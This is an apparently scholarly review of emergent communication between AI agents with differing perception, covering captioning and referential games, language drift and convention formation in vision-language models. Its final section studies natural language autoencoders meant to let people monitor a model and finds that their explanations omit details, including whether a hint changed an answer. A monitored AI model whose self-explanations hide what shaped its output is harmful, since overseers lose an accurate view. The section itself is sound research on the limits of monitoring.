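Ochiai and colleagues conclude that a useful code requires the listener to filter captions by its own perception, and that matching images with captions is not enough. But the matching classifier also uses the listener's own visual features, so the comparison is between two ways of judging by the listener's own perception. It shows that the quality of the judgement matters a great deal.

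Agents that accept every proposal can even do worse than agents that don't communicate, as happened with the fruit categories in the naming game. In one simulation by Taniguchi and colleagues, each agent saw its own flat projection of the objects. The match with the true categories (1 is perfect) was 0.916 for agents that judged proposals, 0.653 for agents that did not communicate and 0.466 for agents that accepted every proposal.

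### Whose perception the captions followed

The next table gives each agent's fit to its own frozen features, first without and then with communication. Averages over both agents can't show whether each agent's captions stayed true to its own perception. A positive private-structure bias means an agent's captions lean towards its own perception.

| Agent | Fit by RSA | Fit by probe | Private-structure bias |
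|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pair, agent A | 0.082 → 0.161 | 0.057 → 0.310 | undefined |
| Identical pair, agent B | 0.075 → 0.162 | 0.043 → 0.313 | undefined |
| Milder pair, large DINOv2 | 0.082 → 0.139 | 0.057 → 0.308 | +0.022 → +0.031 |
| Milder pair, small DINOv2 | 0.041 → 0.118 | 0.025 → 0.273 | +0.004 → −0.024 |
| DINOv2–MAE pair, DINOv2 | 0.082 → 0.134 | 0.057 → 0.162 | +0.043 → +0.077 |
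| DINOv2–MAE pair, MAE | 0.298 → 0.078 | 0.335 → 0.127 | +0.287 → −0.037 |

(The large DINOv2 agent has the same fit without communication in every pair, because its partner then makes no difference.)

Communication made the captions of five of the six agents fit their own perception better. Both agents in the milder pair improved in this way. Their common code was slightly closer to the large network's perception, but by no more than the variation between runs. An agent that has to agree with a partner whose perception is moderately different can therefore develop captions that describe its own perception better than those it develops alone.

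The MAE agent's fit fell on both measures. Its bias also changed sign in all three runs, and the change remained when Ochiai and colleagues recalculated the bias with a correlation that allows for ties. The agent's captions lost much of their connection to its own perception and took on some of the structure of the DINOv2 agent's. Of the two parts of the bias, the partial correlation between the captions and the MAE agent's own perception dropped from 0.297 to 0.070, while the partial correlation with the DINOv2 agent's perception rose from 0.010 to 0.107.

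Even so, the MAE agent became better at matching its own captions with images. Its caption-to-image score, measured entirely in its own trained space, rose from 13.6% to 36.2%, and its image-to-caption score rose from 32.2% to 53.4%.

Ochiai and colleagues also report that the captions' lean towards DINOv2 had practical consequences. When matching an image to one of the other agent's captions, the DINOv2 agent was right 70.3% of the time and the MAE agent 47.7%. Matching a caption to an image did not show the same advantage, as the DINOv2 agent was right about 33% of the time and the MAE agent about 38%. The lean in the captions is therefore better established than any advantage in using them.

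Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*. Two agents formed categories of emotion from facial movements, voices and a simulated bodily signal, which represented how pleasant a state is and how aroused the body is. In one condition, agent B's arousal signal had a quarter of its normal strength. When the listener judged the other agent's proposals, communication raised the match between the agents' signs and the actors' intended emotions from 0.28 to 0.34 for agent A and from 0.09 to 0.20 for agent B. When the agents accepted every proposal, the scores were 0.02 and 0.03. Across all five conditions, neither agent's average score fell when the listener judged the proposals.

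That result doesn't contradict the MAE agent's loss, because the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the signs matched emotions that people recognise, which is a form of conceptual content. They also generated the bodily signals from those emotions, so a sign that followed the emotions would usually suit both agents. The MAE agent's captions may also have become more meaningful to people while fitting its features less well, but Ochiai and colleagues do not report how well its captions matched object categories before communication.

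### How fit can fall while retrieval rises

RSA and the probe measure fit by comparing captions with the encoder's frozen features, and both depend most on the directions in which those features vary most. Retrieval instead uses the features after the agent has passed them through a trained layer, which can amplify small differences and suppress large ones.

Suppose each picture shows one of eight equally common kinds of object, and the kind is unrelated to the picture's brightness. Brightness accounts for 90% of the variation in an agent's features, and the kind of object accounts for the other 10%. The agent could use its captions to convey either the brightness or the kind of object.

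| What the captions give | Variation explained | Right image out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark (2 captions) | 90% | 20% |
| Kind of object (8 captions) | 10% | 59% |

If the agent switches from brightness to objects, its fit falls from 90% to 10% while its retrieval score almost triples. This only requires the differences between objects to be clear enough for the trained layer to detect.

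MAE's features may be this lopsided. *How Mask Matters* (2022) found that they become concentrated in fewer and fewer dimensions as MAE trains. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) constructs a case in which a network of this type fills in hidden parts as well as possible even though all its features lie along a single line. In such a space, a few captions that follow the main direction can explain much of the variation.

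The MAE agent's results without communication fit this explanation. Its probe score of 0.335 was the highest of any agent, with or without communication. But its caption-to-image score of 13.6% was lower than the 20% it would have reached with two equally common captions that it interpreted perfectly. Its captions also varied less than they did with communication. The summed entropy of the five token positions, which is an upper limit on the information in a caption, was about 3.9 bits without communication and 5.9 bits with it. The MAE agent thus seems to have replaced a crude code that followed its dominant features with a richer code that followed them less closely. Confirming this would require knowing which pictures shared a caption before communication, which Ochiai and colleagues do not report.

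RSA can give crude codes higher scores in other agents too. In the milder pair, the large DINOv2 agent's fit was 0.109 when it accepted everything and 0.082 when it did not communicate, even though the agents that accepted everything had only about 3.5 captions.

How much a feature varies is also a poor guide to its importance in a network. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that had learned to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the layer just before the output and the hard one for only about 5%, even though the network used both in the same way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that, as a result, RSA can rate two networks that perform the same complicated computation as less similar to each other than to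 a network that computes only simple features.

The MAE agent's lower fit shows that its captions stopped following the pattern of distances in its feature space, which is what private perception means here. It does not prove that they stopped describing things its encoder represents. Someone who cares more about what an agent can recognise than about which pictures it treats as similar might reasonably consider the change an improvement.

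Fit could fall even though the listener judges every caption by its own perception, because it judges in the trained space rather than by its frozen features. It trains on the captions it has accepted, which teaches it to emphasise whatever features predict those captions. If it accepts some captions from the DINOv2 agent early on, when its judgements are still largely arbitrary, later captions of the same kind will seem to fit better. The listener also compares each proposal only with a caption it has just produced itself, not with the captions it would have developed alone.

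### Mismatch, or something about MAE?

MAE appeared in only one pair, with a partner that perceived very differently. Ochiai and colleagues did not train two MAE agents together, so it's unclear how much of the decline in agreement and retrieval came from the mismatch and how much came from features that any agent would have trouble using.

Both networks divide a picture into small patches and add an extra slot, called the class token, to summarise the whole image. They took each agent's perception from this token, which is known to be weak in MAE. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, point out that MAE is trained only to reconstruct patches, so no part of its objective applies to the class token. They found that this token draws mainly on its own earlier state and spreads the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches, relevant or not. Networks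 trained to give similar features to different views of a picture, such as DINOv2, concentrate on fewer patches.

Przewięźlikowski and colleagues obtained better features from MAE by training a small component to pick out the relevant patches. The patches contained useful information that was missing from the class token. The MAE agent's frozen "perception" in the captioning game may thus be a poor summary of what its encoder represents. Its captioner receives the encoder's whole output, including the patches, so its captions may also describe things that the fit scores don't reflect.

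The order in which the agents speak is another possible cause. In every pass through the photographs, agent A speaks first, and agent B trains on A's captions before speaking itself. Agent A always had the large DINOv2 network, so the lean towards its perception could come partly from speaking first. The identical pair can't settle this because private-structure bias is undefined there. Order alone can't explain the MAE agent's loss of fit, since the small DINOv2 agent also spoke second and its fit rose. Swapping the roles of DINOv2 and MAE would be an easy test.

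The agents may also have had unequal influence, because the acceptance rule favours the one whose features distinguish more sharply between captions. If most captions fit the MAE agent's features about equally well, it would have accepted most proposals, while the DINOv2 agent would have refused more. Ochiai and colleagues plot only the average of the two agents' acceptance rates, so such a difference would not be visible.

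Three runs are too few to measure these effects precisely. The MAE agent's probe score without communication averaged 0.335 with a standard deviation of 0.252, so its fall to 0.127 is uncertain. The fall in RSA is clearer, since the standard deviations were 0.113 before and 0.058 after. The bias changed in the same direction in all three runs, but this would happen by chance one time in four if both directions were equally likely.

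Ochiai and colleagues also excluded a fourth run, in which accepting everything had led to the same caption for every picture. In the milder pair, the normal rule worked at least as well in that run as in the others, with a fit of about 0.15 for both agents. Excluding the run therefore makes accepting everything look less harmful than it was, without making the normal rule look better. They give no results from that run for the DINOv2–MAE pair, where another run would have been most useful.

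The findings also give little evidence about agents that look at a scene from different places. In the tests, both agents saw the same picture. During training, each saw a random crop covering at least 80% of the photograph, sometimes mirrored. Even these small changes may have favoured DINOv2, which, unlike MAE, had learned to ignore differences between views of the same picture.

### The photograph as a shared signal

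Ochiai and colleagues conclude that shared symbols can arise "from local perceptual evaluation alone". The agents had no common reward, but they were guaranteed to be looking at the same photograph for every proposal.

Because both agents were guaranteed to see the same photograph, each photograph gave them an example of how one agent's perception corresponds to the other's. They went through 118,000 photographs 40 times. If the pictures had been paired at random throughout training, so that the speaker might caption a dog while the listener looked at a chair, the listener could have learned nothing about its own picture from the caption, and neither agent could have worked out how the other's captions relate to its own features.

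In Taniguchi and colleagues' account of joint attention, this pairing is what connects the agents. The researchers assume that both agents attend to the same object and do not model how the agents do so. They suggest varying how reliably the agents share an object, which would show how much the agents depend on it. In the captioning game, an experimenter could give the agents different photographs in a tenth or half of the rounds and see how quickly agreement and fit decline.

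Zhang and colleagues' agents may have received even more help from the pairing. One agent had recordings of male actors and the other had recordings of female actors, and paired recordings represented two reactions to the same event. If the experimenters matched the recordings by emotion, as this implies, the pairing itself indicated which recordings belonged to the same category.

Referential games also rely on pairing, since the speaker's target is always among the listener's candidates. The pairing therefore can't explain why the two kinds of game gave different results, but it still gives the agents a good deal of outside help when the reward is removed.

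### Why mismatch did less harm in the referential game

Mahaut and colleagues found that using different encoders made little difference on familiar pictures when messages had 64 numbers. In the captioning game, caption-to-image retrieval was less than half as good for the DINOv2–MAE pair as for the pair with identical encoders.

The conflict depends partly on which results one compares. Mahaut and colleagues' mixed pairs did far worse than matching pairs on unfamiliar pictures such as faces, and on familiar ones the scores were too close to 100% for a useful comparison. Mahaut and colleagues also did not use MAE, and most of their encoders had learned from the same labelled photographs. Ochiai and colleagues' pair with moderately similar encoders lost only 13.5 percentage points in caption-to-image retrieval.

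The games also differ in the reward, in how agents learn from each other and in the kind of message they send.

| | Referential game (Mahaut and colleagues) | Captioning game (Ochiai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What training improves | The listener's choice of image | Each agent's own model of the captions it has chosen |
| What the speaker learns from the listener's response | How to change each number in its message | Nothing |
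| Message | 16 or 64 continuous numbers | Five tokens from a vocabulary of 100 |

The shared reward trains both agents to find whatever information the listener can use. If a small difference in the speaker's features corresponds to a large one in the listener's, the speaker will learn to amplify it. The captioning game does not train the speaker this way. Only the listener trains on the result, so the speaker does not learn whether the listener accepted its caption. A speaker adapts to its partner only later, when it takes its turn as listener.

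In Mahaut and colleagues' experiments, however, agents learned poorly from reward alone. When messages were limited to one symbol from a vocabulary of 256, a population trained with gradients that passed through the message won 62.4% of games. Agents trained with REINFORCE used the same kind of channel but learned only from the reward, and they won 5.6%, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. The gradients accounted for most of the difference, although better tuning might have helped REINFORCE, which has worked in other referential games. Gradients may be especially useful to agents with different encoders because they specify how the speaker should change its message to suit the listener's features.

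The type of message seems to matter less. Switching from 64 numbers to single symbols opened a gap of seven percentage points between matching and mixed pairs. Mahaut and colleagues also tried nearly discrete messages that gradients can still pass through, in which 16 numbers form small groups and the numbers in each group add up to 1. Matching pairs then won 84.4% and mixed pairs 82.2%, a difference much smaller than the variation between pairs. On new categories the gap was wider, at 63.9% against 45.6%. Pitzer and Mihai likewise found that agents that shared a sense needed fewer bits to communicate than agents with different senses. Narrow channels can thus make a mismatch more harmful, but on familiar material all of these gaps are much smaller than the drop in the DINOv2–MAE pair.

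The most plausible explanation is that the captioning agents had no direct way to learn what their partner could use, and that MAE's weak summary features made this worse. Testing the DINOv2–MAE pair in a referential game with five-token captions could separate the two causes. If the pair did well when trained with gradients and a shared reward, MAE's features would not be the main obstacle.

Such a test should measure how closely messages fit the speaker's and the listener's features, as well as how often the pair succeeds. Mahaut and colleagues did not measure this fit, so a mixed pair that won 99% of its games could have had a code as one-sided as the captions of the DINOv2–MAE pair.

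## Agents that already share a human language

In most of the games so far, the tokens had no meaning at the start, so an agent could not misuse them. English words already have meanings outside the game. An agent that starts with English, like Matsui and colleagues' pretrained captioners, can therefore write captions that fit its own features and help its partner succeed but mislead everyone else who reads them. Researchers call this loss of ordinary meaning language drift.

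A human language could also help agents that perceive differently, because each has already learned to connect the same words with its own features. Few studies test this directly. In most studies the partners have the same encoder or no visual encoder, so the results are about agreement rather than differing perception.

### How English drifts

The early experiments predate today's large vision-language models. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, set up a game with two translation networks. Agent A translates a French sentence into English, and agent B translates A's English into German. Both had learned translation from TED talk transcripts, but in the game they translated photo captions. B trained on the correct German caption, and A's reward was the log-probability that B assigned to that caption, with no reward for good English.

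The dataset had human captions in all three languages, so Lee and colleagues could score the English and the German separately. The table gives BLEU scores against the human captions.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only B learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluent English and for matching the photograph | 23.7 | 27.9 |

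When both agents learned, the score for A's English fell by more than half, while the score for B's German rose eight points. B gained six points on its own by getting used to captions, so the drift in A's English added only about two.

One pair of agents came to use "punk" to mean "child". A wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human English caption contained "child", although no training sentence connected the two words. A turned a French caption about a child on a rock into "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and B translated this into correct German. Because the two agents had adapted to each other, B could recover meaning from the sentence that an English speaker could not.

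Lee and colleagues tried two additions to A's reward. The first was the log-probability of A's sentence under a language model trained on ordinary English. This favours fluent sentences whether or not they are accurate, so a sentence about democracy would score well even if the French caption described elephants. The second, visual grounding, addresses that problem by scoring how well A's sentence fits the photograph that the French caption describes. A separate network, trained to match photographs with captions, computes this score.

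With both additions, the BLEU score of the English recovered to 23.7, or to 26.2 when the language model had learned from photo captions instead of encyclopaedia articles. Lee and colleagues no longer found swaps like "punk". Grounding without the fluency reward brought the score only to 14.2, so by this measure most of the improvement came from the fluency reward. But BLEU largely reflects surface form, and grounding helped with words that carry content. Adding it to the fluency reward raised the share of the human version's verbs that A reproduced from 18% to 26%, and the share of adjectives from 21% to 33%. The German improved too, so the agents could succeed without the English drifting, which the original reward had done nothing to prevent.

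The photographs affected only the reward, and neither agent received them. The experiment therefore tests whether two agents keep a common language, but it does not test how they cope with different perceptions.

### When people take the listener's place

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested for language drift by training each speaker with an artificial listener and then putting people in the listener's place. The speaker had to describe one of two similar cartoon scenes about two characters, Mike and Jenny, so that the listener could pick it out.

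| Speaker | Success with artificial partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner without tuning | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner with all its language weights tuned on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captioner tuned on the reward while still practising captions | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioner, with a learned choice among 20 of its captions | 83% | 86% |

People who read the invented code could only guess which scene it described. Tuning the captioner on the reward alone made it more useful to its partner but less useful to people. People did best with a speaker that left the captioner unchanged and learned only which caption to send. It ranked captions higher if they were probable descriptions of the target and a listener was unlikely to match them with the other scene.

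Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, sentences stop being grammatical, as in "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, a word changes meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the partner learns to take more from a sentence than its words mean. This is harder to notice because the sentence is still fluent and true.

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the artificial listener picked the target. The researchers suggest that the pair might have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for the picture with the darker pixels.

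Perception contributed to this. Both agents started with the same pretrained vision network, so the people were the only partners who perceived differently. When the speaker could change only how it chose captions, the artificial listener won 88% of games and people won 92%. When both agents' vision networks could change as well, the artificial listener won 96% and people won 88%. People had written all the captions, but the captions became less useful to people as the agents adapted their perception to the game. The change is small, and Lazaridou and colleagues did not measure how the agents' features changed.

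Lazaridou and colleagues trained four speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions, because a listener that no longer learns cannot adopt private meanings. People's success rose from 69% to 75% with a captioner tuned under a penalty for departing from its original language, and from 81% to 86% with a speaker that chose among captions. It changed by three points or less with the other two speakers.

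### Captions for a frozen reader

In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) used a frozen listener on a much larger scale. Their main captioner, ClipCap, combines a frozen vision network with the language model GPT-2. The listener is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Like the listener in the basic referential game, CLIP turns dot products into probabilities. The captioner's reward is the logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives the target. With 99 distractors, the reward is close to 0 if the caption clearly fits the target best, and −4.6 if it fits all 100 images equally well. The captioner learns from this reward through REINFORCE, so this training requires images but no human captions.

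After the captioners were tuned, CLIP picked the right image out of 100 more often, rising from 74.2% to 84.8% of the time with a captioner trained and tested on COCO photographs, and from 82.5% to 94.4% with one trained and tested on web images. With captions written by people, it picked the right image 76.3% of the time on COCO and 81.6% on the web images.

The wording changed most for web images. The original captioner, trained on text that accompanies pictures online, described one image as "digital art selected for the #", exactly as the human caption did. After tuning, it wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Its overlap with the human web captions fell from 7.3 to 3.9 BLEU. On COCO photographs, where the human captions describe what is visible, its overlap rose from 8.5 to 14.0.

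A fall in BLEU therefore does not always indicate a loss of meaning. Agent A's English in the translation game and these captions both moved away from the human versions, but the English became hard to read while the captions became more informative. On web images, the tuned captions helped people pick out the target better than either the original captioner's texts or the human ones.

ClipCap and the listener used the same CLIP encoder, so they did not perceive images differently. Dessì and colleagues also tuned BLIP, a captioner with a different encoder. Tuning again improved retrieval and made the captions more similar to human ones, including on datasets not used for tuning. If both agents already connect English words with images, a captioner can evidently learn to write captions that work for a frozen listener that perceives differently.

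Dessì and colleagues did not compare the tuned captions with either network's features, so it is unclear whose perception the captions follow. The reward depends entirely on CLIP's vectors, so mentioning a detail that stands out in BLIP's feature space does not raise the reward if CLIP barely registers that detail. Tuning could have made BLIP's captions more useful to CLIP but a worse fit to BLIP's own perception, as happened to the MAE agent in the captioning game.

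### Describing the same things again

People who repeatedly talk about the same objects settle on short names for them. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models do the same. A director saw twelve pictures of baskets in a certain order. A matcher had the same pictures plus some extras, and had to put the right baskets in that order. They could exchange unlimited typed messages, and they played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time.

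The study included 32 pairs of people and 18 pairs in which both partners were GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, with its reasoning switched off.

| | Human pairs | Model pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first round | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy in the fourth round | over 90% | 77% |
| Change in total words per round | −75 | +11 |
| Change in turns per round | −4.1 | −0.3 |
| Change per round in words that describe baskets | −37 | −2 |
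| Description words reused from the round before | over 50% | at least 60% |

The model pairs initially used about three times as many words as the human pairs, and none of their changes in effort differed reliably from zero. One human pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent" by the third round, while a model director described a picnic basket in as much detail in the fourth round as in the first.

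The models reused at least as many of their earlier words as people did, because they kept repeating the same long descriptions. Reuse is therefore poor evidence that two partners have formed a convention unless their messages also get shorter and still work. Similarly, agreement between invented codes means little unless the messages also distinguish the images.

Some of the fall in accuracy came from directors that described the wrong basket or lost track of the order, so it is weaker evidence about communication than it looks. In a small follow-up with reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 pairs still got 92% to 100% right in the fourth round, though they remained wordy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model showed no ability to build common ground. The wordiness supports this strongly, but the accuracy results support it less.

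Pairs of a person and a model had more trouble. When the model directed and a person matched, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. When a person directed, they needed more words and turns than any other kind of pair.

In the main model pairs, both partners were copies of one model, so they had the same encoder. Only the follow-up paired different models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50%, whichever model directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended at 8% when GPT-5.2 directed and at 63% when Claude did. There is too little evidence to attribute these results to the encoders, because each pairing had at most two runs, the models differ in much more than vision, and Zeng and colleagues did not pair Gemini or Claude with a copy of itself. As with MAE in the captioning game, a mismatch between partners would produce the same scores as a partner that is poor at the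 task.

### Learning to be brief

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions if training rewards it. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a speaker describe one of four images at a time to a listener. Each image came up five times. Both agents were versions of Google's open model Gemma-3-12B. In every turn, the speaker produced four descriptions, and the listener guessed an image for each.

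Training made the shortest description that led to the right guess more probable relative to every description that was longer or had led to a wrong guess. For example, if the four descriptions had twelve, seven, five and three words, and only the three-word one failed, training would favour the five-word description over the others. Training never compared descriptions from different turns, so it did not directly teach the speaker to shorten its messages as the game went on.

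Vaduguru and colleagues then let the speaker play with people, using new images. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract figures that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, people responded 52% faster. The speaker dropped words that did not help, and in one game it stopped mentioning kites because two of the four photographs had them.

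Both parts of the criterion, success and brevity, mattered. A speaker trained only on success did well, but its messages grew 7% longer over a game. A speaker trained only on brevity gave such poor descriptions that GPT-5-mini, another listener in the tests, did little better than chance.

The speaker and its training partner came from the same base model, so training did not deliberately pair agents that perceive differently. People, and presumably GPT-5-mini, process images differently from Gemma, but the shortened descriptions worked with both in tests. One likely reason is that the training listener had learned from human captions and stayed fixed while the speaker learned. The study did not measure how well the short descriptions fitted the speaker's own features.

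In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used instructions alone to get brief descriptions from GPT-4o. They asked it to invent a concise language for a set of ten images and describe one of them in it. With descriptions of about ten characters, a second copy of GPT-4o identified the right flag 89% of the time, compared with 79% for descriptions in ordinary English. The invented language also did better at every length tested on everyday photographs. Receivers that were not told about the invented language generally did worse. Here too the partners had the same encoder, so the gain in efficiency shows only what two copies of one model can agree on.

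Agents can also add words to a language they already have. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents pictures of strange creatures, rocks and artefacts that have no names. In each round, two agents looked at the same picture and succeeded if they gave it the same invented word. In one run with five agents and five objects, the agents stopped disagreeing after 165 rounds. With twenty agents and ten objects, they took about 4,600 rounds on average to reach 95% consensus.

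The framework links each invented word to the English words closest to it in CLIP's feature space. Every agent has the same frozen CLIP encoder, which makes these links consistent across agents. With different encoders, two agents might use the same invented word for a rock while one linked it to "coral" and the other to "metal". Success in the game would not reveal this difference, because it depends only on whether the invented words match.

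### Describing a network's internal states

A speaker can also describe a network's internal state instead of a picture. In a natural language autoencoder, one network writes a short English explanation of an activation, the list of numbers that a language model computes at one point while processing a text. A second network tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. Training reduces the cosine distance between the rebuilt activation and the original. The explanations are meant to let people monitor the model by reading them.

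Denamganaï treats training as a referential game in which the listener reconstructs the target, and monitoring as one in which a reader must distinguish a true account of the model from false ones. Both networks in the autoencoder start as copies of the language model whose activations they handle. The two networks therefore have no difference in perception to overcome, but the English they use may not keep its ordinary meaning.

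Good reconstruction does not guarantee that, as Denamganaï's proof about swapped words implies. In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, Zhang and Turner started one autoencoder off with implausible explanations. After training, it accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for the standard version. But only 0.7% of its claims counted as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version.

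Denamganaï tested the released autoencoders for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on about 95 conversations each. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight false versions of each account with one or two claims changed. A second language model, the judge, read the autoencoder's explanation of an activation from the end of the conversation and chose the account that the explanation supported. The score is the share of false versions that the true account beats, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%.

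The wording of the accounts can give the answer away, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from other conversations. The gain from the right explanation is

(score − score with a wrong explanation) / (1 − score with a wrong explanation).

For Qwen, the judge scored 61.5% with the right explanation and 56.3% with a wrong one, which is 12% of the possible improvement. For Gemma, the figure was 26%. A judge that read the conversation itself achieved almost 100% of the possible improvement, so the test was solvable. The explanations were much better at conveying the general subject. The judge scored 86% with Qwen's explanations when the false accounts described other conversations.

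The explanations might have failed on details because the two networks had developed private meanings. If so, the network that trained with the writer should get more from the explanations than an outsider. Denamganaï checked this by letting each model's rebuilding network read the other model's explanations, comparing every account with the explanation in its own feature space. Qwen's network had no advantage over Gemma's on Qwen's explanations. Gemma's network gained 12 points more than Qwen's from Gemma's explanations, which suggests some private meaning. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, Gemma's network did 18 points worse than Qwen's, a reversal that remains unexplained.

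At most one of the two pairs therefore has private meanings, yet both pairs' explanations were poor at separating true accounts from false ones. The more likely cause is that the explanations omit details or get them wrong. Training never requires an explanation to rule out a similar but false account, so an explanation can score well by conveying the general subject.

A final test examined whether the explanations showed that a hint had changed the language model's answer, which the conversation does not reveal. The model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activation could tell the two cases apart. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about whether it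 had mattered. Fluent English explanations can therefore omit information that a simple probe finds in the features they are supposed to describe.
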